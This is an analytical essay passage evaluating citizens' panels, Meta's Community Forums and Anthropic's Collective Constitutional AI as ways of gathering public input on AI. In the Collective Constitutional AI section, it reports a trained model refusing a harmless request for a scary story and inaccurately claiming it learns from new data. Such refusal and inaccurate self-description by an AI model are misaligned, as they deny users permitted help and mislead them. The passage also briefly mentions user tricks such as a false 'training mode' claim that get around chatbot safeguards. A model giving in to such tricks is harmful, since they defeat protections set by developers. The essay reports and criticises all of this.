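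The Belgian members had a clear aim on some subjects; for example, they all seem to have wanted fewer people to fall for deepfakes. On other subjects, their aims conflicted. They wanted the EU to lead on global agreements and also to develop AI quickly, but acknowledged that such agreements could slow Europe down. They wrote that the EU must strike a balance but didn't say what a good balance would be.

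The organisers had also asked the members for a vision instead of recommendations, fearing that specific advice would soon be out of date. But a vision is hard to improve in the theorem's sense. For example, the members' first message is that AI must help people without replacing them. A reader can agree or disagree with this, but would struggle to describe a better version.

In England, the members compared what they heard with their own hopes, which may have differed from member to member, but they shared an aim in the recommendation on work. Most of the other recommendations are about who should take part in decisions, and the members did not state a common test of whether this would improve those decisions.

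No panel had results from trials that would have helped its members choose between proposals. All three partly meet the condition.

### Panels with a narrower subject

A narrower subject should make it easier for a panel to agree on an aim and learn enough to judge proposals. In 2024, IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patient organisations, scientists and industry, held a citizens' jury on AI in health care. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that 24 jurors examined expert evidence and ethical issues over 12 weeks. They had much longer to think between sessions than the English members did.

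However, the jury's conclusions were broad. Its 24 members made 25 recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jurors believed AI in health care should always work alongside humans. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, they also asked for an independent regulator, a commissioner and a national strategy for the next five years. Whether a new regulator would work depends on facts about law and institutions, as with the Swiss proposal for a federal AI office.

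Unlike the Belgian and Swiss lotteries, the Irish recruitment began with an open call. RTÉ announced that any adult living in Ireland could apply. The Irish Times describes the jury as representative of the population, but an open call mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. In health care, many of those people are patients, who may know things about hospitals that a random sample would not. So the open call could have increased useful diversity while making the group less typical of the public.

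*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* reports on a 2023 Australian jury that was asked a more precise question: "Under which circumstances, if any, should artificial intelligence be used" to detect or diagnose disease? The Sortition Foundation recruited 30 adults through random invitations, with quotas for gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. They worked online for 15 days and met in Sydney for three.

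This question makes several of the conditions easier to meet. Jurors can ask how many cancers a system misses and how many doctors miss, and compare the two. An organiser can test whether the jurors understand what a false alarm is. A narrow problem may also require fewer different approaches, so a group of 30 is more likely to contain them. The jurors could still disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found early, and a precise question doesn't help meet the aggregation condition if members can't revise each other's work.

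But narrowing the question also weakens the case for choosing people by lot. If a problem has measurable results and skill carries over from one case to the next, specialists probably have an advantage. Landemore and Sakai themselves would leave predictable problems to experts. Panels chosen by lot may be best suited to questions in between, where members can recognise a better answer but no profession has most of the useful ideas. One example might be how a hospital should tell patients that AI helped with their diagnosis.

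### Catastrophic risk

The Belgian, Swiss and English panels made no recommendations specifically about catastrophic risks, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone kill very large numbers of people.

The English members came closest. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction among the topics they had wanted to hear more about at the summit and the Fringe. The global governing body they recommended might work on this, but the recommendation doesn't mention it. The Fringe was also an unlikely place to learn about the subject because, according to Connected by Data, its organisers had wanted to talk about AI's present effects on society, and not only about existential harms.

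The Belgian report opens with a member's poem that compares AI to the splitting of the atom. The members also cited treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines as examples for global agreements on AI, but they wanted those agreements to cover ethics, the climate and social justice. Under ethics, they included rules for AI in armed conflict, and elsewhere they insisted that humans remain responsible for what machines do in war. They did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI altogether.

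In Switzerland, 63% of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. The assembly made work one of its five issues but mentioned loss of control only in the preamble. There, the members called for limits on the decisions that AI systems make by themselves, but none of their proposals would set such a limit.

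Panels like these would probably have left catastrophic risk out of their recommendations whether it was serious or not, so the omission doesn't show that the members considered the risk and found it small. The Swiss organisers don't list it among the topics of the talks, and the Belgian organisers deliberately excluded explanations of how AI works. The English members watched the summit's closing session, but then had only one morning to write about everything they had heard that week.

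## Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums are much larger than the panels chosen by lot. Participants rate a list of ready-made proposals, spend a weekend learning about and discussing them, and then rate them again, but they don't write recommendations together. According to Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), the first forum on AI was meant to gather feedback on the principles people want to see in new AI technologies. The forums are a fairly good way to learn about such preferences, but they are much less suited to finding out which design or policy would work best.

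### The procedure

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the October 2023 forum carried out the usual steps of a deliberative poll.

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed members of its online panels. The survey included the proposals, five quiz questions about AI, and a question about whether people would like to join an online discussion.
2. The organisers split those who said yes into people they would invite and a control group, which received no briefing and took part in no discussions.
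3. Participants received briefing material with arguments for and against the proposals.
4. They met by video in small groups. Software, not a trained moderator, managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to talk, stepped in when someone was uncivil, and moved the group on to the next proposal.
5. Each group agreed on questions, which experts answered in a session for everyone.
6. Participants and controls took the survey again.

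According to Democracy Technologies, one of these two sessions was about how chatbots should give guidance and advice, and the other was about how they should interact with people.

Meta sponsored the forum and picked the countries. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design and reported the results. The lab developed its discussion software with another Stanford team. The Behavioural Insights Team, an applied behavioural research firm, helped design and run the event, wrote educational material, and analysed a sample of the discussions. An advisory committee checked the briefing material and supplied many of the experts.

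Chang and colleagues do not say who wrote the 38 proposals. The participants can't have written them, because the proposals were already in the first survey. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to have several possible solutions. In 2023, the proposals covered matters such as which sources chatbots should use, what they should remember and how human they should seem. Participants could say how a companion chatbot should behave, but no proposal was about whether Meta should offer one.

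The wording of some proposals also included a benefit. For example, participants rated whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience". The briefing gave arguments on both sides, but a proposal that said only that chatbots should keep people's conversations might have scored lower.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
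| People surveyed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Share of invited who took part | 32% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Controls who finished | 362 of 472 | 236 of 291 | 272 of 350 | 238 of 389 |

YouGov surveyed people who had already signed up to answer surveys, and 9.4% of them, or 1,545 people, took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and consider them generalisable to each country's population. But these weights can't correct for an interest in technology. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high when such products were less than a year old.

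Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). After the discussions, participants in Brazil and Spain gave their highest average ratings (8.27 and 8.15) to letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. Germans gave their highest rating (7.94) to limiting chatbots to friendly companionship and ruling out romance. Americans gave theirs (7.67) to making chatbots that provide information consistent and predictable, not edgy. The lowest-rated proposal in all four countries was to make chatbots as humanlike as possible even if users don't know about it. Its average ranged from 2.07 in Germany to 3.32 in Brazil.

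The next table gives the proposal in each country on which the participants' change differed most from the control group's.

| Country | Proposal | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if users don't know | 5.08, 4.02 | 5.75, 5.85 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 5.32, 5.80 | 6.02, 5.49 |
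| Spain | Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 7.32, 8.15 | 7.33, 7.17 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if users don't know | 5.11, 4.15 | 5.14, 4.77 |

American participants became nearly one point more opposed to the secret use of past conversations, but the controls moved by more than a third as much without any discussion. In Germany, about half of the difference between participants and controls came from a fall in the controls' support, so that half is hard to attribute to reading and discussion.

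Chang and colleagues compared how participants' and controls' opinions on 36 proposals changed in four countries, and found a statistically significant effect in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum changed some opinions, but most changed about as much as the controls' did. They reasonably point out that an opinion can also be worth knowing if people still hold it after a weekend of counterarguments.

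The control groups were not perfect matches. About 61% of invited people didn't take part, while only 26% of the controls failed to finish, so the participants may have been keener than the controls from the start. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum, when chance would produce about two differences. The German effects are therefore less certain than the others.

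### The 2024 forum on AI agents

Meta's next forum on AI, held in October 2024, was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) lists the same countries, reports 1,033 controls, and treats the forum as five separate deliberations.

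Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants and controls had similar demographics and attitudes toward AI. It gives no response or dropout rates.

The participants discussed 19 proposals. They preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default or ask only once. They also wanted agents to report the tasks they complete and to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear to the user. They favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

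Opinions of AI improved in all five countries. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 76.0% to 87.8% in Turkey, but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI also rose, from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants learned some facts about AI but, according to Stanford CDDRL, still found the more technical ones difficult, such as what it means for an AI system to hallucinate, or make things up.

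Meta's summary of the results focuses on participants' support for agents that remember their users and adapt to local culture. It mentions that participants wanted transparency and control, but leaves out their discomfort with agents that act without making clear that they are doing so.

### The forums and polls of 2025

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI wearables, especially glasses that can record what the wearer sees. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports 550 participants across the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers the 319 Americans.

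The share who wanted glasses to record only on the wearer's instruction rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to glasses that watch constantly and decide by themselves what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Only 15.2% of Americans wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in private, and the same share wanted governments to decide.

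Some of these increases came from people who had been undecided. For example, support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the share without an opinion fell by about as much. The average rating rose from 4.05 to 4.25, which was not a statistically significant change.

American participants preferred to let individuals decide how to use the glasses in public, while Indian participants slightly preferred to leave it to governments. Both could be right if institutions or customs make government rules work better in India. But if one answer is best for both countries, at least one group preferred the wrong one after a weekend of deliberation.

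The same month, Stanford ran an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

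Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had safeguards, such as a requirement to ask for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of inferring them from location or language.

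Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. That may well be true, but most people would probably support safeguards in a survey whether or not those safeguards worked. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said more companies would join another forum in 2026.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also used the method on legislation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. This subject suits the theorem better than a chatbot's personality does. People who disagree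 about regulation may still agree that fewer applicants should lose a job or a flat because of a software error, and a researcher could measure whether a rule achieves that.

### Verdicts on the conditions

The Meta and industry-wide forums all used the same format, so they get the same verdicts.

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Not met | Participants wanted different things and had no trial results to compare proposals. |
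| Capability | Cannot be told | The quizzes tested facts about AI, not judgement of the proposals. |
| Diversity | Partly met | Participants raised different ideas, but the surveys asked only about the organisers' proposals. |
| Pool size | Not met | People worked in groups of about ten, with little exchange between them. |
| Aggregation | Not met | Participants rated proposals and could not improve them. |

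The same conclusions about pool size and aggregation would apply to the Colorado poll, because it used the same method. Its participants may have come closer to sharing a standard.

When Meta chooses difficult topics, it looks partly for ones on which many people are likely to have varying perspectives, which makes a shared standard unlikely. In 2023, Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely than older Americans to support letting people use chatbots for romantic relationships, for any legal purpose, or for help with their relationships with other people. The gaps narrowed somewhat after the discussions but persisted. This looks like a disagreement about how people should live, which an expert panel can't settle.

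On other questions, participants had more of a common aim. Most people presumably want a chatbot's sources to be accurate, and 84% of German participants approved of drawing on peer-reviewed research and major press outlets. But to find out which sources would work best, they would have needed something like the error rates of chatbots that use different sources.

The participants varied in age, education and experience with AI, and their discussions brought out different ideas, but the briefing could still have narrowed the range of those ideas. At the wearables forum, 56.5% of the American participants used a chatbot beforehand that answered questions only from the briefing material. This may have helped people who found the documents hard to read, but they couldn't use it to learn about options the briefing had left out.

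### Quiz scores and capability

The 2023 quiz had five questions, including what it means when a chatbot hallucinates and what kind of data large language models learn from. The briefing material contained all the answers.

| | Average share correct on five questions, before and after | Correct on hallucinations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30%, 34% | 25%, 33% |
| Germany | 36%, 48% | 40%, 60% |
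| Spain | 35%, 45% | 29%, 46% |
| United States | 41%, 50% | 34%, 50% |

These gains are worthwhile for one weekend, but participants started from a low level. In 16 of the 20 question-country combinations, fewer than half the participants answered correctly even after the forum. Only 24% of the Americans and 21% of the Spaniards knew what kind of data the models learn from. Chang and colleagues give quiz results only for participants, not controls, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same questions twice.

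Even a perfect quiz score would not show that people could tell a better proposal from a worse one. In 2023, participants considered how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a machine. Among Americans, support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, while support rose from 27% to 37% for a periodic reminder and from 30% to 39% for a single notice at registration. Whether this was an improvement depends largely on how soon people forget a notice and how soon they start to ignore a repeated one, and the quiz covered neither. An organiser could get better evidence by asking participants, before and after the weekend, to predict the results of an experiment with such notices.

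Opinion on a factual question also moved in opposite directions in the 2023 and 2024 forums. In 2023, more participants in all four countries agreed after the discussions that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots, with agreement in Spain rising from 43.6% to 54.2%. In 2024, agreement with a nearly identical statement fell. The countries and the type of AI were different, so both changes could have been towards the truth, but they could also reflect what the briefing or the experts emphasised.

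In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's announcement of the 2023 results, Broxmeyer confuses learning with changing one's mind. She writes that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions, but that figure matches the increase in the share of German participants who knew what a hallucination is. The largest change on any proposal in a national sample was about 16 points.

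### Large samples and small groups

A random sample of 393 Americans can estimate the views of the population to within about five percentage points, and a random panel of 40 to within about 15. This is a good reason to prefer a large forum for measuring preferences.

The forum's size helps much less with problem solving, because the participants never all work together. Stanford University reports that the 2023 forum consisted of 166 small groups. Suppose again that one person in 20 has a useful approach to a problem. The American sample would almost certainly include some people who do, probably about 20. But a group of ten has only a 40% chance of including one, so about 100 of the 166 groups would have nobody with that approach. Those groups might never hear of it, even if someone in another group had it.

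An idea could reach other groups if someone turned it into a question for the experts. This had limited use, because a session with hundreds of people can take only a few questions, and the experts respond rather than the other participants. The Swiss panel's groups could at least comment on one another's proposals.

Separate groups can be an advantage if someone keeps the best result, as the experimenters did with the light-bulb puzzles. Meta's forum had 166 separate discussions but no step for comparing the groups' ideas and keeping the best. A forum of this size could become a tournament if each group wrote its own version of a proposal and new groups then improved the most promising ones.

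### Ratings and joint improvement

Ratings can lose minority arguments like those made in the wearables forum. Most participants rejected glasses that always monitor their surroundings and automatically choose what to record, mainly because of privacy. But some said that glasses which process their surroundings without asking could help disabled people, for instance by reading text aloud to someone with poor sight. Others thought the glasses should turn on automatically in an emergency.

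A group drafting a rule could have combined these points by requiring the wearer's instruction except for certain aids and emergencies. The survey's three options were constant processing, requests for permission, and full control by the wearer. Participants could change their ratings of these options but could not add the exception, so several groups may have raised a better proposal without affecting the survey results.

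Because people rate each proposal separately, they also don't have to reconcile their answers. In Brazil, 78.2% of participants wanted developers to train chatbots to offer friendship but not romance, while 63.7% wanted users to be free to interact with chatbots in any lawful way. At least 41.9% must have supported both. Perhaps they thought that users should be free to seek romance and chatbots should refuse, but a group drafting proposals would have had to explain how the two fit together.

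In the Hong–Page theorem, when one member finds a better answer, the whole group adopts it. A forum participant with the best argument can persuade up to nine others in the same group, which hardly changes a national average. The average may still be a good guide to what people want, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is also a guide to what is correct. That claim would need an argument about voting or averaging.

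### The case for deliberative polling

The features that make the forums a poor match for the theorem are often useful in a survey. Participants don't have to agree on a joint text, so they are under less pressure to give in, and their disagreements stay visible. After the 2023 forum, 54% of Spanish participants wanted humanlike chatbots and 33% didn't. A panel writing a joint text might have hidden this split by calling for the right balance.

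The method also addresses some weaknesses of the panels chosen by lot. The Belgian, Swiss and English panels had no control groups, so nobody can tell how much of the members' growing optimism came from the event. Stanford's forums used controls, and the 2023 report includes quiz results, unlike the panels' accounts. Software that manages speaking time may also help quiet participants.

Fishkin favors the method because surveys usually record the opinions of people who have hardly thought about a subject. Many people will have no opinion at all on a new technology. Before the 2023 forum, 23.5% of Americans had no view on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should answer questions outside that role. The share fell to 12.9% afterwards. If a company is going to consult the public anyway, it seems better to ask people who have heard the arguments on several sides.

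This case depends on the balance of the briefing and the choice of experts. The outside reviewers at the Industry-Wide Forum and the advisory committee in 2023 were useful safeguards. Because a control group receives no briefing, it can't show whether the briefing was biased, or whether people changed their minds because of the discussion, the experts or the reading. Another group that received only the briefing would help separate these effects.

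The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and in every one, more participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the forum than before. This helps show how people react to a weekend forum on AI, but the forums might have produced this increase whether or not AI is good for the participants.

Meta describes its 2023 results as a source of "lasting direction", but the American figures give some reason to doubt this. In 2023, 49.8% of American participants saw a positive impact before the forum and 54.4% afterwards. In 2025, the shares were 38.2% and 47.2%, so the 2025 participants were less positive after deliberating than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. The samples and topics differed, but a company that relied on the 2023 answers could easily misjudge what informed Americans thought two years later.

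Publishing the results has helped outsiders check claims like these. In April 2025, the lab announced that Meta was supporting independent researchers who would evaluate the forum data and publish papers on it.

### What Meta changed

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists three effects of the forum. Participants' wish for transparency guided features such as notifications to users. Their views on past conversations informed the company's strategy on what chatbots should remember. The forum also helped a design team decide to give AI agents a more neutral default style.

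Meta doesn't describe what it would have done otherwise, so these effects are hard to verify. Its account of the results on chatbot memory is also selective. Meta writes of an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. Between 74% and 84% of participants favoured this, but in every country more people favoured a version that also let users see and delete their history. After the discussions, support for using past conversations if users know rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, although Broxmeyer writes that the discussions increased it.

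An earlier forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's name for its virtual worlds, is a clearer example. Meta says this forum played a direct role in its decision to offer creators mute assist, a tool that uses automatic speech detection in public worlds.

Meta promised in 2025 to publish more about how it uses the forums' results. Its pages on the 2024 forum and the Industry-Wide Forum describe what participants wanted but list no product changes. On wearables, Meta says only that it briefs its product teams on the findings.

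## Collective Constitutional AI and other online statement voting

While participants in Meta's forums could only rate proposals written by others, participants in Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 exercise, could also write their own statements. This let them introduce unusual ideas, but they couldn't improve one another's statements, and the selection rule favoured statements that almost everybody already accepted.

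### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers couldn't balance the sample by race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't cover it.

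Two screening questions also limited recruits to people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In trial runs without this screen, people had submitted confused and off-topic statements. Anthropic assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never read about it or discuss it, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

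Participants voted in a modified version of Polis, a statement-voting tool, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 opening statements as examples of usable rules. They took seven of these from the constitution (a list of principles for training a model) that Anthropic's staff had already written for Claude.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these decisions were judgement calls. For example, the moderators dropped a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record, because it was about access to the product rather than how a chatbot should answer.

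At least nine of the 21 opening statements appear in the final list in nearly the same words, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own constitution. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view that the opening statements are unlikely to have made a material difference because participants added so many others. Participants might have written the nine anyway, since few people would object to a rule against endorsing torture or slavery, but the public's list is still a little less independent of Anthropic's constitution than it looks.

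Participants cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic reports an average of 34 votes each, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. The two figures may come from different stages, because the company removed invalid participants at some point. If everyone had voted on all 275 statements, there would have been 275,550 votes, so participants cast about 14% of the possible votes.

### The consensus score

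Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. In the raw data, one had 708 members and the other 386. Anthropic then used the tool's consensus score to choose statements:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The cut-off was 0.723. Here are two invented statements with the same support overall.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
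|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 88% | 85% | 87% | 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.75 | Kept |
| Statement 2 | 97% | 70% | 87% | 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.68 | Dropped |

Statement 2 fails because the smaller group likes it less, even though the larger group is almost unanimous. To pass, a statement needs about 85% support in each group if both support it equally, or about 72% in one group if the other is unanimous. The real statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and many were high enough to pass.

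Anthropic's staff set the cut-off to match the length of the company's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They wanted the two lists to be comparable and worried that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. The cut-off was therefore not based on a theory of how much agreement is enough. If the constitution had contained 60 ideas, a public statement would have needed more agreement to be included.

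The scores near the cut-off are also rough estimates. The average statement received about 139 votes, of which about 49 would have come from the smaller group if both groups voted at the same rate. With 49 votes, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The median score was just below the cut-off, so quite a few statements probably passed or missed it by chance.

Staff then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints next to the company's own 58. About half the concepts in the two lists overlap. The public's list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and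 it more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

### How the trained model behaved

Constitutional AI is a method for training a chatbot to follow such principles. An AI model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers use many of these choices to train another model to score responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

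Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own, which it called the standard constitution. The training was otherwise identical, including the prompts. The company later decided that using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to any of them.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
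| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems answered correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by users | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, rated by users | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Stereotype bias | Lower in all nine areas | Higher in all nine areas |

The user ratings are Elo scores, based on chats in which people talked to two models at once and picked the response they preferred. The 22-point gap is small, and means that people would pick the higher-rated model's response about 53% of the time. It isn't clear which model the gap favours, because Anthropic's paper labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

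The main result is that the public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine areas tested, with the largest gaps in disability and physical appearance. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the text. For example, a story mentions a grandfather and his grandson, and the question is which of them couldn't work the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model that relies on stereotypes will pick the grandfather. Anthropic calls the result "a clear but small difference". In a policy memo from December 2023, it claims more strongly that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences" to how a model behaves.

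On questions from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were two to three percentage points less like those of real respondents than the other model's were. This held across the political spectrum. Anthropic suspects the reason is that the rules on impartiality led the public model to decline more often to give an opinion.

### Better behaviour and correct principles

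These tests measure a model's behaviour, so they can support a narrow form of Landemore's claim that public input can make a model better. Training on this list seems to have made this model rely less on stereotypes. The tests don't show that the improvement came from asking the public, because the lists also differed in length, wording and tone, and Anthropic's staff had edited the public's statements. A better test would compare several lists from members of the public with several from specialists, all of the same length and in the same style.

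The tests also don't show that the public's principles are correct. The public model stereotyped less, but researchers had decided beforehand that less stereotyping is better. One of the 75 principles is that a chatbot should be as unbiased and objective as possible "regardless of topic", and no maths or bias score can show whether that is the right policy for a question about, say, abortion. Nor did the tests measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

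Anthropic published some sample answers. Its researchers chose prompts that would bring out differences, so the samples don't show how common each kind of answer was, but they do show how training on a popular rule can change a model's answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model answered that it had no view. Most people would probably consider the public model's answer better.

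Other principles had worse effects. One favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When a researcher asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. The standard model answered, more accurately, that its training had fixed what it knew. The principle about learning had apparently made the public model less truthful, although several others are meant to promote honesty.

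Another principle favours the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a scary story, the public model refused and the standard model wrote one. The people who voted for this principle may only have meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten anyone who doesn't want to be frightened. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour, which might have helped them notice such problems.

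### Verdicts on the conditions

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Partly met | Participants agreed on many aims but not on what to do when those aims conflict. |
| Capability | Cannot be told | Nobody tested whether participants could foresee what a rule would do. |
| Diversity | Partly met | Participants added new ideas, but the screen and the consensus rule both narrowed the range. |
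| Pool size | Partly met | The sample was large, but people who had not followed AI news could not join. |
| Aggregation | Not met | Participants could not revise one another's statements. |

The participants agreed with each other more than members of most political groups do. On the typical statement, the majority led by about 75 percentage points. But they judged each rule separately, and popular rules can conflict. Under one principle, the chatbot should go along with the conversation "without filter", and under another, it should not help with unlawful acts. Anthropic left such trade-offs to the model. The theorem's shared standard would have to rank two responses when each satisfies a different principle.

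For the capability condition, the screening questions checked only whether people had come across AI, not what they understood about it. Two of the 75 rules, those about learning and scariness, suggest that voters missed some consequences, but two are too few to judge the condition "not met".

The best evidence of diversity is a principle against being "easily led astray from rules through tricks", such as a user's claim that the chatbot is in training mode. Such tricks can get around a chatbot's safeguards, and none of Anthropic's 58 principles covers them. The principle is perhaps the exercise's closest parallel to Landemore's solar lamps, because the idea came from outside the company and met the consensus rule.

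The large sample was more useful here than in Meta's forum because a statement could reach people throughout the sample, instead of only the nine others in a small group. If one person in 20 has a useful approach, a sample of 1,002 should contain about 50 such people, and any of them could have submitted it as a statement. But writing statements was optional, so it's possible that none of them did.

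### Why a popular statement may not be the best one

The exercise differs most from the Hong–Page theorem in how it aggregates contributions. A participant who saw how to improve a statement could only submit a new version, and people voted on the two versions separately.

The public constitution contains an example of the problems this can cause. Under one principle, the chatbot should not provide information unless it is highly confident that the information is valid. Under another, it should admit that it doesn't have definite answers. A group drafting together might have combined these into a more useful rule, such as giving uncertain information but stating how uncertain it is. Instead, participants approved both statements, and both went into the constitution as separate principles.

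Only the staff combined ideas, and they did so after the voting had ended. For instance, they merged three statements about racism and sexism into one principle. Merging also removed information about how often people had raised a subject. At least ten statements about objectivity became four principles, and Anthropic says it isn't sure it made the right trade-off. Its account describes no later vote by participants to accept or reject the final 75 principles.

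Another difficulty is that the consensus rule measures how many people already recognise a statement as good. The two puzzles that Amir and colleagues studied show when this works. Suppose 17% of each group can solve a puzzle and all of them support the correct answer when they see it. On the loop puzzle, where anyone can check an answer by tracing it, 88% of the others would accept it too. About 90% of each group would agree, so the correct answer would score 0.81 and pass. On Geography, where checking takes a lot of thought, only 36% of the others would accept it. About 47% of each group would agree, so the correct answer would score 0.22.

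An idea can fail even if nobody opposes it, because participants who were unsure could choose "pass", which doesn't count as agreement. If 80% of each group agree with an unfamiliar idea and the other 20% pass, it scores 0.64 and Anthropic drops it. The diversity condition relies on unusual ideas, but such an idea would need about 85% support from people who had no chance to hear the reasons for it.

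Vague statements have an advantage in the voting because they are hard to disagree with. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and others are to choose the most worthwhile or most acceptable one. It's hard to see how these would help a model choose. Of the eight opening statements that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial, only the one on conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final list. Statements about free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy are missing.

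The organisers could have reduced these problems while keeping the large sample. For statements that narrowly failed, they could have asked people who disagreed or passed to explain why, then let others write new versions for a second vote. Anthropic suggests that letting participants deliberate could produce "a more reflective public voice".

### The defence that the exercise sought shared values

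Anthropic could reply that this criticism misses its purpose, which was to find out what Americans want from a chatbot, not to have them solve a problem with a best answer. Its paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that aligning AI with human values means finding principles that people widely accept as fair, not discovering the true moral theory and programming it in. If that is the aim, a filter for agreement is a sensible tool, because an idea that only one person understands isn't a shared value, even if it is brilliant.

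This defence is sound within its limits, but it no longer relies on the theorem that diversity beats ability. A list can accurately show what people want without being evidence that a chatbot that follows it will do more good than another chatbot.

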